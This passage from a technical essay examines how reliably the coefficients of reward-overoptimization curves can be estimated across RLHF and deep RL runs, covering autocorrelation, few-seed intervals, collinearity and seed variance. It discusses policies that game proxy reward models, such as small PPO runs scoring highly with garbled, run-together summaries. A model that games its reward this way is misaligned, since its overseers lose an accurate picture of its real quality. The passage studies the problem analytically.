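independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, a hundred checkpoints are worth about 2.6. Science of Doom's *statistics and climate* (2011) gives the same correction as a multiplier on the standard error, which here is √39, or about 6.2. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact value for a hundred measurements is 3.2.

Ordinary least squares assumes independent errors, so its standard errors are too small, by a slightly different factor for β than for an average. With a hundred evenly spaced checkpoints up to d = 10, and again with ρ = 0.95, the true standard error of β is nearly five times what the least-squares formula gives, even if the analyst knows the noise level. In practice the software estimates the noise from the scatter around the fitted curve. Because the errors drift slowly, the curve can follow part of the drift, and the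 remaining scatter has only about half the true variance. The true standard error is then six to seven times the reported one.

The usual remedy is to replace n with the effective sample size. In a temperature-trend example in *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, this correction raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.98 to 2.51, the value for between seven and eight effective observations. The interval becomes much wider, but the trend remains significant. Estimates of ρ from short series tend to be too low, so the correction is usually too small.

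Smoothing adds to the problem because it makes neighbouring points more alike without adding information. Raychev and colleagues smoothed their KL values with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which replaces each value with one from a polynomial fitted to nearby values. They said that their plot of the smoothed values doesn't establish a safe divergence threshold.

Even a perfect correction for autocorrelation would only give the right uncertainty for one run's own curve. Estimating σ_b takes more runs.

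### Analysing several runs

Lazic recommends two ways to handle repeated measurements. One is to reduce each unit to a summary and analyse the summaries. Here that means fitting α and β to each run separately, then treating the k fitted pairs as the data. The ordinary formulas for a mean and its standard error apply to those pairs, and autocorrelation within a run no longer matters because each run contributes only one value of each coefficient.

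The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which fits all the runs together. Its fixed effects are the recipe's average α and β, and its random effects are each run's departures from those averages. The model estimates the averages, the between-run variances and the within-run noise at the same time. It can give less weight to runs that have fewer checkpoints or cover a shorter range of d. When all runs have the same checkpoints and similar noise, the two methods give nearly the same average coefficients. *grafify online* describes a web app that offers both methods and requires users to average repeated measurements of the same unit before they fit a simple linear model.

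A mixed-effects model can't compensate for a lack of runs. With random effects on both coefficients, fitting it requires estimating the variance of each coefficient across runs and the correlation between the two. Three runs provide only three pairs of coefficients, so software will often return a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1.

Some RLHF researchers already treat each run as one observation when they plot gold reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interpolates each of three runs onto a common grid of KL values and computes a 95% bootstrap interval at each value. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and measures how much their average varies. The same method would work for α and β if we refit them to each resampled set of runs.

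With only three runs, a bootstrap interval can be too narrow. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, and one of them, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest run three times. The same is true of the highest run. Since 3.7% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, the simplest (percentile) interval stretches exactly from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. For a symmetric distribution this happens a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Rahman (2026), in *Notes on Reward Scaling Laws*, suggests refitting a curve to bootstrap samples when 10 to 20 seeds are available, and using simpler summaries of the spread for three to five.

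### Why errors in α and β go together

Estimating both constants of the reinforcement learning formula requires separating the effects of d and d log d, which are very similar because the logarithm changes slowly. Between d = 5 and d = 10, log d rises only from 1.6 to 2.3, so d log d is always between 1.6 and 2.3 times d. Over a short enough range, d log d is almost a constant multiple of d, which statisticians call collinearity. The correlation between the two (measured from zero, since the fit has no intercept) is 0.987 for d = 1, 2, ..., 10 and 0.996 for ten evenly spaced points from 5 to 10.

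As a result, many pairs of coefficients fit almost equally well. The curve with α = 1.06 and β = 0.33 stays within 0.1 of the curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.30 everywhere from d = 1 to d = 10. That is about the noise in one measurement with 100 prompts. Yet β differs by 10%, and the predicted peaks are at 83 and 106 nats, respectively. Noise that raises the estimate of α therefore nearly always raises the estimate of β too.

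The best way to reduce error in the coefficients is to measure over a wide range of d. With ten measurements, the standard error of β is 3.6 times as large when d runs from 1 to 3, where KL reaches 9 nats, as when d runs from 1 to 10. A run that stops early may therefore give an imprecise estimate of β even if its gold reward is measured very precisely.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) encountered a similar problem with a different curve, an S-shaped function of computing power fitted to rewards from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its constant A is the level at which reward finally settles, and B controls how steeply reward approaches that level. For one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, fitting the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. Fitting the whole run instead raised A by under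 2%, to 0.655, and lowered B by 8%, to 1.56.

They also trained three independent runs of one recipe to see how much the constants vary. A varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. Rounding up was sensible, because a fourth run of the same recipe has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. They said that a margin for B was hard to estimate. To compare B between two methods with similar A, they proposed setting A to the average of the two values and refitting.

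Gao and colleagues took the same approach for PPO when they held α fixed across proxies. It assumes that every run has that α. If a run's true α is 1.1 and the analyst fixes it at 1.0, the fitted β changes to compensate. With measurements at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, a true β of 0.30 is fitted as 0.252. The run's gold reward peaks at a KL of 207 nats, but the fitted coefficients put the peak at 382.

Fixing α can also conceal variation. Suppose one run has a true α of 1.0 and a true β of 0.30, and a second has 1.06 and 0.33. With α fixed at 1.0 for both, the fitted β is 0.30 for each run, and the runs appear identical. A small spread in β across seeds is therefore reassuring only if the analyst also reports the fits with α free.

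### From the coefficients to the predicted peak

For reinforcement learning, the predicted peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1). KL is the square of d, so

$$\log \mathrm{KL}^* = 2\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 2.$$

An error in the ratio α/β is doubled and added to the logarithm of the peak KL, which means that it multiplies the peak itself. With α held at 1.0, a 10% change in β has these effects:

| β | α/β | Peak KL (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
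|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 3.70 | 223 | 4.0 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.33 | 3.03 | 58 | 2.5 |

A small relative error in β changes log KL* by about 2α/β times that error. When α/β is 3.33, a 10% error in β changes log KL* by about 0.67, or KL* by roughly a factor of two. When α/β is 5, the same error changes KL* by a factor of about e, or 2.7. A robust proxy has a small β and therefore a large α/β, which makes its peak harder to locate.

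Missing the peak reduces the gold reward less than these factors suggest, because the curve is flat at the top. If a run stops at x times its true peak distance, the formula implies that it keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the highest gold reward. Suppose a developer stops at 106 nats, expecting the peak there. If the true peak is at 58 or 223 nats, the policy still has about 94% or 95% of the highest gold reward, respectively. Larger errors lose more, especially when the run goes past the peak. Stopping at a quarter of the peak KL keeps 85% of the reward, while stopping at four times the peak KL keeps 61% and stopping at 7.4 times keeps none.

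In best-of-n, the peak is at d* = α/(2β), so a 10% error in β moves d* by about 10% and the KL at the peak by about 20%. With α = 1.0 and β = 0.20, the peak is at 6.3 nats. Changing β to 0.22 or 0.18 moves it to 5.2 or 7.7 nats. The error is much larger in the number of samples to draw, because n grows exponentially with KL. The peak is at about 1,400 samples per prompt for β = 0.20, 475 for β = 0.22 and 6,100 for β = 0.18.

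So far only β has varied. When both coefficients are uncertain, the delta method gives an approximate variance for their ratio by treating it as linear near the estimates:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\hat\beta}\right) \approx \left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^2\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)}{\alpha^2} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)}{\beta^2} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)}{\alpha\beta}\right].$$

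The standard error of log KL* is twice the square root of this. The covariance term is negative when errors in α and β rise and fall together, and it can remove much of the uncertainty. For one run with ten checkpoints at d = 1, 2, ..., 10 and independent noise of 0.1, the standard errors are 0.031 for α and 0.015 for β. If we ignore the covariance, the ratio has a standard error of 0.20, so the peak KL is uncertain by about 40%. Including the covariance reduces the standard error to 0.07 and the uncertainty in the peak KL to about 14%. Collinearity increases the uncertainty of each coefficient more than that of the peak they jointly predict. Papers that report separate standard errors for α and β should also report the covariance, since readers need it to calculate the uncertainty of the peak.

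But that covariance comes from measurement noise in a single run. Between runs, the covariance depends on whether a seed that gains quickly early in training also declines quickly. If α and β each vary by 10% from run to run and are unrelated, a typical run's peak KL is off by a factor of 2.6. A correlation of 0.9 between them would reduce the factor to 1.35, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 3.2. Estimating this correlation requires repeated runs with α left free.

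The delta method is also unreliable when β is close to zero relative to its standard error. For such cases, Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends Fieller's method, which gives a finite interval for the ratio when the denominator is significantly different from zero. Otherwise the set of plausible ratios is unbounded, and Franz cites a proof that any method that always produces a finite interval can be arbitrarily far from its stated confidence level. An unbounded answer makes sense for overoptimization, because if the data are compatible with β = 0, they are also compatible with a gold reward that never declines, and no finite KL budget follows from them.

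Averaging the predicted peaks of several runs is risky for the same reason. Franz notes that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, because occasional denominators near zero produce enormous results. Taking an exponential makes these results larger still. Even when no denominator is close to zero, the average is pulled upwards. The three peaks in the table above average 129 nats, while the peak calculated from the average β is 106 nats. Averaging log KL* and converting back gives 111 nats.

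### Three runs, worked through

Suppose a group trains three policies with different seeds, holds α at 1.0, and obtains β values of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the standard error of the mean is 0.03/√3 = 0.0173. Because the group estimated the standard deviation from only three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, from the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, instead of the normal distribution's 1.96. The half-width is 4.30 × 0.0173 = 0.0745, and the interval for β is about 0.225 to 0.375.

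With α fixed, the peak KL depends only on β and falls as β rises, so the ends of the interval for β convert directly into the ends of the interval for the peak KL. It is best to convert the unrounded values of β, 0.2255 and 0.3745, because the exponential also magnifies rounding errors. The peak KL could be anywhere from about 28 to 960 nats.

The same data can look far more precise. If each run has ten checkpoints at d = 1, 2, ..., 10 with independent noise of 0.1, three ways of counting the evidence give these intervals:

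| Treated as independent | 95% interval for β | Implied peak KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The middle run's 10 checkpoints | 0.294 to 0.306 | 94 to 121 |
| All 30 checkpoints, pooled | 0.290 to 0.310 | 86 to 133 |
| The 3 runs | 0.225 to 0.375 | 28 to 960 |

The interval from the middle run contains neither of the other runs' peaks, which are at 58 and 223 nats. Pooling all 30 checkpoints hardly helps. The pooled data include the differences between runs, but the regression treats those differences as 30 independent errors when there are only three.

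The interval in the last row is wide mostly because the group doesn't know the between-run standard deviation. If the group knew it was 0.03, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the peak would lie between 54 and 249 nats. A few more runs therefore help both by averaging out the differences between runs and by giving a better estimate of their size.

The interval of 28 to 960 nats is for the peak implied by the recipe's average β. A developer about to train one more policy needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the new run's difference from the average. Its half-width is 4.30 × 0.03 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.149, so the next run's β could be anywhere from 0.151 to 0.449, and its peak anywhere from 12 to about 77,000 nats. The upper figure is too large to use as a training budget, so with only three runs the developer can't rule out that a fourth run's gold reward would keep rising throughout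 any practical amount of training.

Letting α vary could narrow or widen the interval. Suppose the three runs have α values of 0.94, 1.00 and 1.06, in the same order as their β values. The ratios then differ much less, and a t-interval on them gives a typical peak between 55 and 212 nats. If the α values are in the opposite order, the interval runs from 8 to about 1,700 nats. Both cases have the same means and standard deviations for α and β.

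These intervals also assume that β, or the ratio α/β, is normally distributed across runs, which may not be true of real runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots gold score and KL separately for each seed, and highlights seeds that overoptimized so strongly that the methods it compares could not recover them in later rounds. If one seed in ten collapses like this, a set of three runs has a 73% chance of including no such seed, and its standard deviation will then reflect only the runs that did not collapse.

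## What did earlier deep reinforcement learning research find about seeds and code details?

Reinforcement learning researchers measured how much results vary between runs several years before anyone fitted α and β. From 2017 to 2020, they did this mostly with simulated robots and Atari games. In the robot tasks, a small neural network learns to move the joints of a two-dimensional cheetah (HalfCheetah), a single leg (Hopper), a pair of legs (Walker2d) or a human-like figure (Humanoid), and earns reward mostly for moving forwards. The usual score is the return, which is the total reward in one episode. These tasks have no gold reward, so the studies measured variation in the same quantity that training optimizes.

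### Ten runs that look like two algorithms

The best-known demonstration of seed effects uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained ten policies on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two average curves were far enough apart to look like results from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper, the same comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.18). Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, included the HalfCheetah result in a broader study.

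The p-value is hard to take literally. If all ten runs come from one distribution and each counts as one observation, a random split should give a value this low only 0.16% of the time. The reported t-statistic and p-value also don't fit a single test, because t = −9.09 from ten runs would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Both papers describe the two figures as averages over the whole of training. Islam and colleagues ran their t-test for another comparison on individual episodes. If they did the same here, the p-value results from pseudoreplication.

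The demonstration doesn't need a significance test, though. The standard deviation of the difference between two five-run averages is √(2/5), or about 0.63, times that of a single run. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO with five seeds on each task, and their standard errors imply that the standard deviation between runs was about 33% of the average return on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper. Two groups of five PPO runs would therefore typically differ by about 21% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Hopper. Five runs give only rough estimates, but PPO's variability clearly differs between tasks.

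Selecting runs makes the problem worse. Henderson and colleagues list seven earlier papers, two of which averaged only their best runs. Islam and colleagues found a public codebase with a routine for finding the best seed. If you draw ten values from the same normal distribution and compare the top five with the bottom five using a t-test, you typically get a t of about 4 and a p-value of about 0.003. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs and suggested using power analysis to estimate how many a comparison needs.

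### Unreported settings and different codebases

Islam and colleagues mainly studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and network size. They examined papers that used TRPO or another popular algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), as a baseline for a new method, and found that each paper used different hyperparameters. When they tuned TRPO themselves, it averaged 3,576 on HalfCheetah after 500 iterations, while the published figure for the same codebase was 1,914. For DDPG, two earlier papers had recommended multiplying all rewards by 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling. A new method can therefore appear to beat a baseline only because the baseline's settings were poor.

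Even with the same settings, different code can give different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network sizes and five seeds each. On HalfCheetah, the average returns were 1,939 for the original code, 834 for the rllab library and 205 for OpenAI Baselines. The gap between the highest and lowest is nearly six standard errors, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain it. But on Hopper, OpenAI Baselines had the highest return, at 2,828. The comparison is imperfect because some of the differences were substantial design choices, such as rllab's use of a linear function instead of a neural network to predict value.

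When they gave PPO a larger policy network on HalfCheetah and left the other settings alone, the average return fell from 2,201 to −1,180. They also report that the KL divergence of each update was on average 33.5 times higher with the larger network. A setting that appears unrelated to KL can therefore change how fast a policy moves away from its starting point.

### Isolating one source of randomness

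A seed usually controls several random choices at once. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these choices. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to predict the return from each possible action. Their version produced identical networks on every run on the same machine. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time and trained five networks in each condition on the Atari game Breakout. They evaluated every network on 100 fixed games, so the spread in scores within each condition came from training.

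| What varied between the five runs | Spread of final scores | Spread of best scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Order of sampled training data | 7% | 21% |
| Numerical differences on the GPU | 12% | 6% |
| Exploratory actions | 17% | 11% |
| Randomness in the game | 38% | 26% |
| Starting weights | 44% | 24% |

Each percentage is the standard deviation divided by the average score. The GPU row is the most surprising because every seed was the same in those runs. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the result is rounded. These rounding differences had no effect on play for tens of thousands of steps. Eventually one changed an action, which changed the experience the network learned from, which changed later actions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. In every group with any randomness, the spread grew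 during training. If RLHF runs diverge in the same way, their gold rewards will differ most at large d, where β also has the most influence on the curve.

The ranking in the table is unreliable because a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The order of the training data ranks as the least important source of variation by final score but one of the most important by best score, because a single network had an unusually high best score. Nagarajan and colleagues found that starting weights caused significantly more spread in final scores than the GPU did, at the 10% level, but they could not separate the effect of starting weights from that of exploration.

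Their deterministic code produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU and software. On a single machine, repeating a deterministic RLHF run would give the same α and β every time, but it would not show what values other seeds would produce.

### Variation between games and between seeds

Some of the spread in scores comes from chance during testing rather than from training. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms, including PPO, with ten seeds on each of five Atari games, and then had every trained network play 100 games. In one of the cases they plotted, all ten networks had similar distributions of scores, so testing each network on only a few games would have made luck look like an effect of the seed. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters when pooled across networks, which suggests that different seeds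 led to different levels of play.

Averages concealed these patterns. One algorithm averaged 2,425 on Q*bert, which was among the scores its networks achieved least often, because they usually scored well above or well below it. On Breakout, Clary and colleagues report an average of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, although individual scores covered nearly the whole range available on the first level. The standard error is presumably that small because it treats all 1,000 games as independent, when only ten networks played them. Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores. This would also apply to β if some seeds collapse and others don't, since the average β might then describe none of the runs.

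### PPO without its code-level optimizations

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the source of PPO's advantage over TRPO in the code. They found nine details in the standard OpenAI implementation that the original PPO paper barely described or left out:

- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean.
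- Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
- Value clipping discourages the value function from moving far from its previous predictions in one update.
- Orthogonal initialization replaces the default starting weights and uses a different scale for each layer.
- Learning rate annealing reduces the learning rate during training.
- Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its overall size exceeds 0.5.
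- Observation normalization rescales the network's inputs to mean zero and variance one.
- Observation clipping cuts off extreme inputs.
- Hyperbolic tangent activations determine how each layer transforms its inputs.

To measure the combined effect of these details, Engstrom and colleagues built PPO-M, which keeps PPO's ratio clipping but leaves the details out, and TRPO+, which adds them to TRPO. They tuned each version separately and trained at least 80 agents for every estimate. The table gives average returns with 95% intervals.

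| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |

Removing the details lowered PPO's return by 15% to 17%. On Walker2d and Hopper, this removed any clear advantage over TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the code details matter more than the choice between the two algorithms, and the scores support this. They go too far in adding that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the details are the same, since TRPO+ beats PPO by 224 on Humanoid. However, TRPO+ had a small tuning advantage, because they searched for its best combination of details but used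 the standard combination for PPO.

A typical study of that period would probably have missed the effect of the code details. On Walker2d, the intervals imply a standard deviation of at least 600 between agents, more than the gap of 557 between PPO and PPO-M. With five agents in each group, that gap would be about 1.4 standard errors.

Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test four of the nine details separately. They trained PPO with every combination of value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and annealing, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect on returns. They also removed ratio clipping, the feature that supposedly defines PPO, and searched for the best combination of the other details. The return fell to 2,867 on Walker2d but was about as high as PPO's on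 Humanoid.

The code details also changed how policies moved during training. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive policies rose throughout training with PPO-M, but with full PPO it peaked halfway through and then declined. If a code detail only made a policy move faster or slower along the same gold-reward curve, α and β would stay the same, because the formula uses d, not training steps. The coefficients would change if the detail led to a different policy at the same d. Returns and the KL between successive policies don't show which of these happened.

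### Which details mattered across 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger test of implementation details, putting more than 50 choices into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. Because choices interact, the researchers varied related ones together at random and included the learning rate in every group. Each configuration's score was the median of three seeds. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of configurations that used it, roughly the best score a developer could expect from trying 20 random configurations of the other choices in the group.

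The learning rate had a very strong effect, although 0.0003 worked well on all five tasks. The starting policy mattered more than the researchers expected. On Humanoid, shrinking the last layer's starting weights raised scores by 66%. Rescaling the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d.

Other choices mattered much less. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch had little effect. Gradient clipping helped slightly, and the exact threshold made little difference. Value clipping lowered performance at every threshold tested. For PPO's ratio clipping, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on every task, though 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. Annealing the learning rate, which Engstrom and colleagues had found important, gave very small gains on most tasks and a 15% gain on one. The choice between the Adam and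 RMSprop optimizers also made little difference.

In this study, "little effect" means only that a well-tuned agent scores about the same with or without the detail. A developer who changes the detail without retuning could see a larger effect. Taking the median of three seeds is also meant to suppress differences between runs, so a detail could make training much less consistent without standing out. For the same reasons, the finding on advantage normalization doesn't rule out an effect on β.

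### Do these results carry over to language models?

The main reason to expect less variation in RLHF is that its initial policy can already write sensible responses. A simulated robot's policy starts from random weights and has to discover useful movements by trial and error over hundreds of steps. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained an agent with 40 seeds on each of five control tasks chosen for their high variance. On some of these tasks, most of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. This kind of failure seems less likely in RLHF.

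Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, develop this argument for language models. They expect fewer large, erratic updates because, after pretraining and fine-tuning, nearly all the probability at each step is on a few tokens. To test this, they trained PPO with several advantage estimators, some noisy but unbiased and others less noisy but biased. The noisiest gave the highest reward, which suggests that noise in the updates wasn't the main obstacle. PPO's ratio clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings after PPO depended little on which of several fine-tuned models the training started from.

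But two runs can diverge through many small, stable updates, so the noise in each update doesn't measure the variance between runs. Ahmadian and colleagues also plotted training reward, but two policies with the same training reward could have quite different gold rewards.

RLHF might show the same kind of sensitivity because the cascading effect doesn't require random starting weights, only a policy that learns from its own output. In the control tasks, Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs from the same weights and the same initial experience, and found almost no correlation between the two runs' scores. Pretraining the part of the network that processes images reduced the average standard deviation only from 181 to 174. This is a weaker form of pretraining than a language model gets, since the rest of the network still had to learn how to act from scratch.

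An RLHF policy also stays near its starting point only if training is short or something keeps it there. Gao and colleagues trained past the peak, mostly without a KL penalty, so the evidence for stable training may not apply that far from the starting point. PPO for language models is sensitive to at least some hyperparameters. Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings with a KL penalty coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. Even Ahmadian and colleagues, who argue that RLHF is a stable setting, describe PPO's hyperparameter tuning as sensitive.

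Bjorck and colleagues also traced many failed runs to network outputs that grew too large. Normalizing one layer and making a few other simple changes cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. The amount of variance on these tasks therefore depended on small details of the code, and high variance was not inherent to using reinforcement learning on them.

RLHF could also vary much less than robot control and still vary too much for α and β to be useful. If its spread were a third of PPO's on HalfCheetah, it would be about 11%. The spread in returns doesn't translate directly into a spread in β, but in the invented example a 10% error in β changed the predicted peak KL by about a factor of two.

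Recent studies that repeated language-model runs found both low and high variation. Across three seeds, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in *WinDOM* (2026), and average scores on mathematics problems varied by about 0.4 points in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). In *QLPO* (2026), accuracy was similarly steady, but average response length had a standard deviation of about 1,000 tokens between seeds. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the differences between seeds were larger than the difference between the two reward functions being compared, and one measured effect changed sign.

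## How far apart do language-model runs land when only the seed changes?

The repeated runs most similar to the experiments behind α and β come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline for summarizing Reddit posts and ran all of it with four seeds at each of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). At the smallest size, two of the four policies overoptimized badly.

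### Four seeds for the whole pipeline

Each seed had its own initial policy, reward model and PPO policy, so the spread between seeds includes variation from every stage of RLHF. Huang and colleagues kept everything else fixed, with one learning rate for all stages and model sizes and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. They had no gold reward model, so they used GPT-3.5 to compare each final policy's summaries with human-written ones.

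The best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of these comparisons, while the two bad 1B policies won less than 20%. The bad policies had moved much further from their initial policies, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and had started to write summaries with the words run together, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

Huang and colleagues report that both runs reached a higher total reward, which is the quantity that training optimizes: the proxy score minus the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalties were 2.5 points at 50 nats and 4.25 at 85. On ordinary validation summaries, the 1B reward models' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The proxies must therefore have given the garbled text very high scores to outweigh the penalties. A developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop either run, and might have picked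 one of them as the best.

Four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often this recipe fails. With two failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 7% to 93%. Huang and colleagues report overoptimization only at 1B, but this is weak evidence that larger models are safer. If two of the twelve policies failed at random, regardless of size, both would be 1B policies 9% of the time.

The 1B reward models also agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Some of the 1B policies' poor results may therefore reflect a proxy that disagreed with the judge from the start, and not only overoptimization.

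### What a split does to a fitted curve

All four 1B runs may have followed the same gold-reward curve, with two of them going further along it. In that case the seed changes where a run ends but not its α and β, and the bad runs would be useful because they cover the wide range of d needed to estimate β precisely. Alternatively, the runs may have followed different curves, with different coefficients, so that the policies would have differed in quality even at the same KL. Distinguishing these possibilities would require win rates at matched values of KL during training, because the final win rates are consistent with both.

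If the curves do differ, fitting one curve to all the runs can give coefficients that describe none of them. Suppose two runs have α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, and stop at d = 4 while they are still improving. Two others have α = 1.0 and β = 0.55, and continue to d = 7 and d = 9, about as far as the bad 1B runs went. By then their gold reward is below that of the initial policy. If someone measures each run without noise at d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are 24 points in total. The options for summarising them give these results:

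| Analysis | α | β | Predicted peak KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two runs that stop early | 1.00 | 0.30 | 106 |
| The two runs that collapse | 1.00 | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| Average of the four separate fits | 1.00 | 0.425 | 15 |
| One curve through all 24 points | 1.22 | 0.66 | 5.6 |

The pooled curve has a higher α and a higher β than any of the four runs. All the runs contribute early points, but only the collapsing runs contribute late ones, so the pooled curve starts near the average of both kinds of run and falls as low as the collapsing runs did. This takes a larger β. Excluding the collapsed runs as failures would give a predicted peak at a KL of 106 nats, about twenty times the KL at which those runs peaked.

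Averaging the separate fits is better than pooling, but the averaged fit peaks at 15 nats, while half the runs peak at 5 and the other half at 106. If a recipe produces two kinds of run, it is more useful to know how often each kind occurs and what its coefficients are, though four runs give a poor estimate of the frequencies.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

The reward models' validation accuracy would not have predicted the split. At 1B, accuracy was 0.628 with a standard deviation of 0.002 across the four seeds. It was 0.669 ± 0.003 at 2.8B and 0.689 ± 0.004 at 6.9B. The gaps between sizes are several times the spread between seeds, so the finding that larger reward models are more accurate is secure. Huang and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward implied by such a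 policy predicted preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward model did for all four seeds at all three sizes.

The average score varied much more than the accuracy. At 2.8B it was 0.925 with a standard deviation of 2.386 between seeds. Most of this is probably harmless, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and each seed can settle on a different one. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI's procedure of shifting the scores after training so that human-written summaries average zero. (The position of zero does matter in one place. Summaries that fail to end within 53 tokens get a fixed score of −1, and how harsh that is depends on what other summaries score.)

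Differences in scale matter more, because shifting the scores doesn't remove them. At 2.8B, the standard deviation of a reward model's scores averaged 1.361 and varied by 0.206, or 15%, between seeds. The variation was 5% at 1B and 4% at 6.9B. Under a fixed KL penalty, the policy gets more reward for the same movement when the reward model's scores are more widely spread.

A simple model shows how much this could change the distance travelled. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward rises almost linearly with d. If it rises by s per unit of d and the penalty coefficient is λ, training maximises sd − λd². The best distance and its KL divergence are

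$$d = \frac{s}{2\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{4\lambda^2}.$$

KL grows with the square of s, so a 15% difference in scale changes the final KL by about 30%. With λ = 0.05, the two bad 1B runs would end at 50 and 85 nats if their proxy scores rose with slopes of 0.71 and 0.92, a difference of only 30%. Real PPO runs may stop before they reach this optimum, and part of the spread in scores comes from differences between posts, which don't push the policy in any direction. Still, the calculation shows that two equally accurate reward models can produce policies with quite different final KLs.

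Huang and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds rose from 0.002 to 0.013 at 1B and from 0.003 to 0.010 at 2.8B, but did not rise at 6.9B. The news set is smaller, which by itself would increase the spread. Still, you would expect accuracy to vary more on unfamiliar text, and this matters for overoptimization because PPO moves the policy towards responses outside the reward model's training data.

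Coste and colleagues trained policies against the average score of five proxy reward models that differed only by seed, and measured how much the five disagreed about the policy's current responses. With clean preference labels, the variance among the five scores started small and nearly tripled during training. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. The seed of a reward model therefore has less effect near the initial policy than far from it. When they also subtracted a multiple of the variance from the reward, so that the policy lost reward for responses on which the proxies disagreed, the variance grew by only about 20%.

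Their final win rates fit the same pattern. The table below compares optimizing against the ensemble that penalises disagreement with optimizing against each of the five single proxies, using the noisy labels. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the five single-proxy policies.

| Proxy size | Ensemble's win rate, best-of-n (%) | Ensemble's win rate, PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
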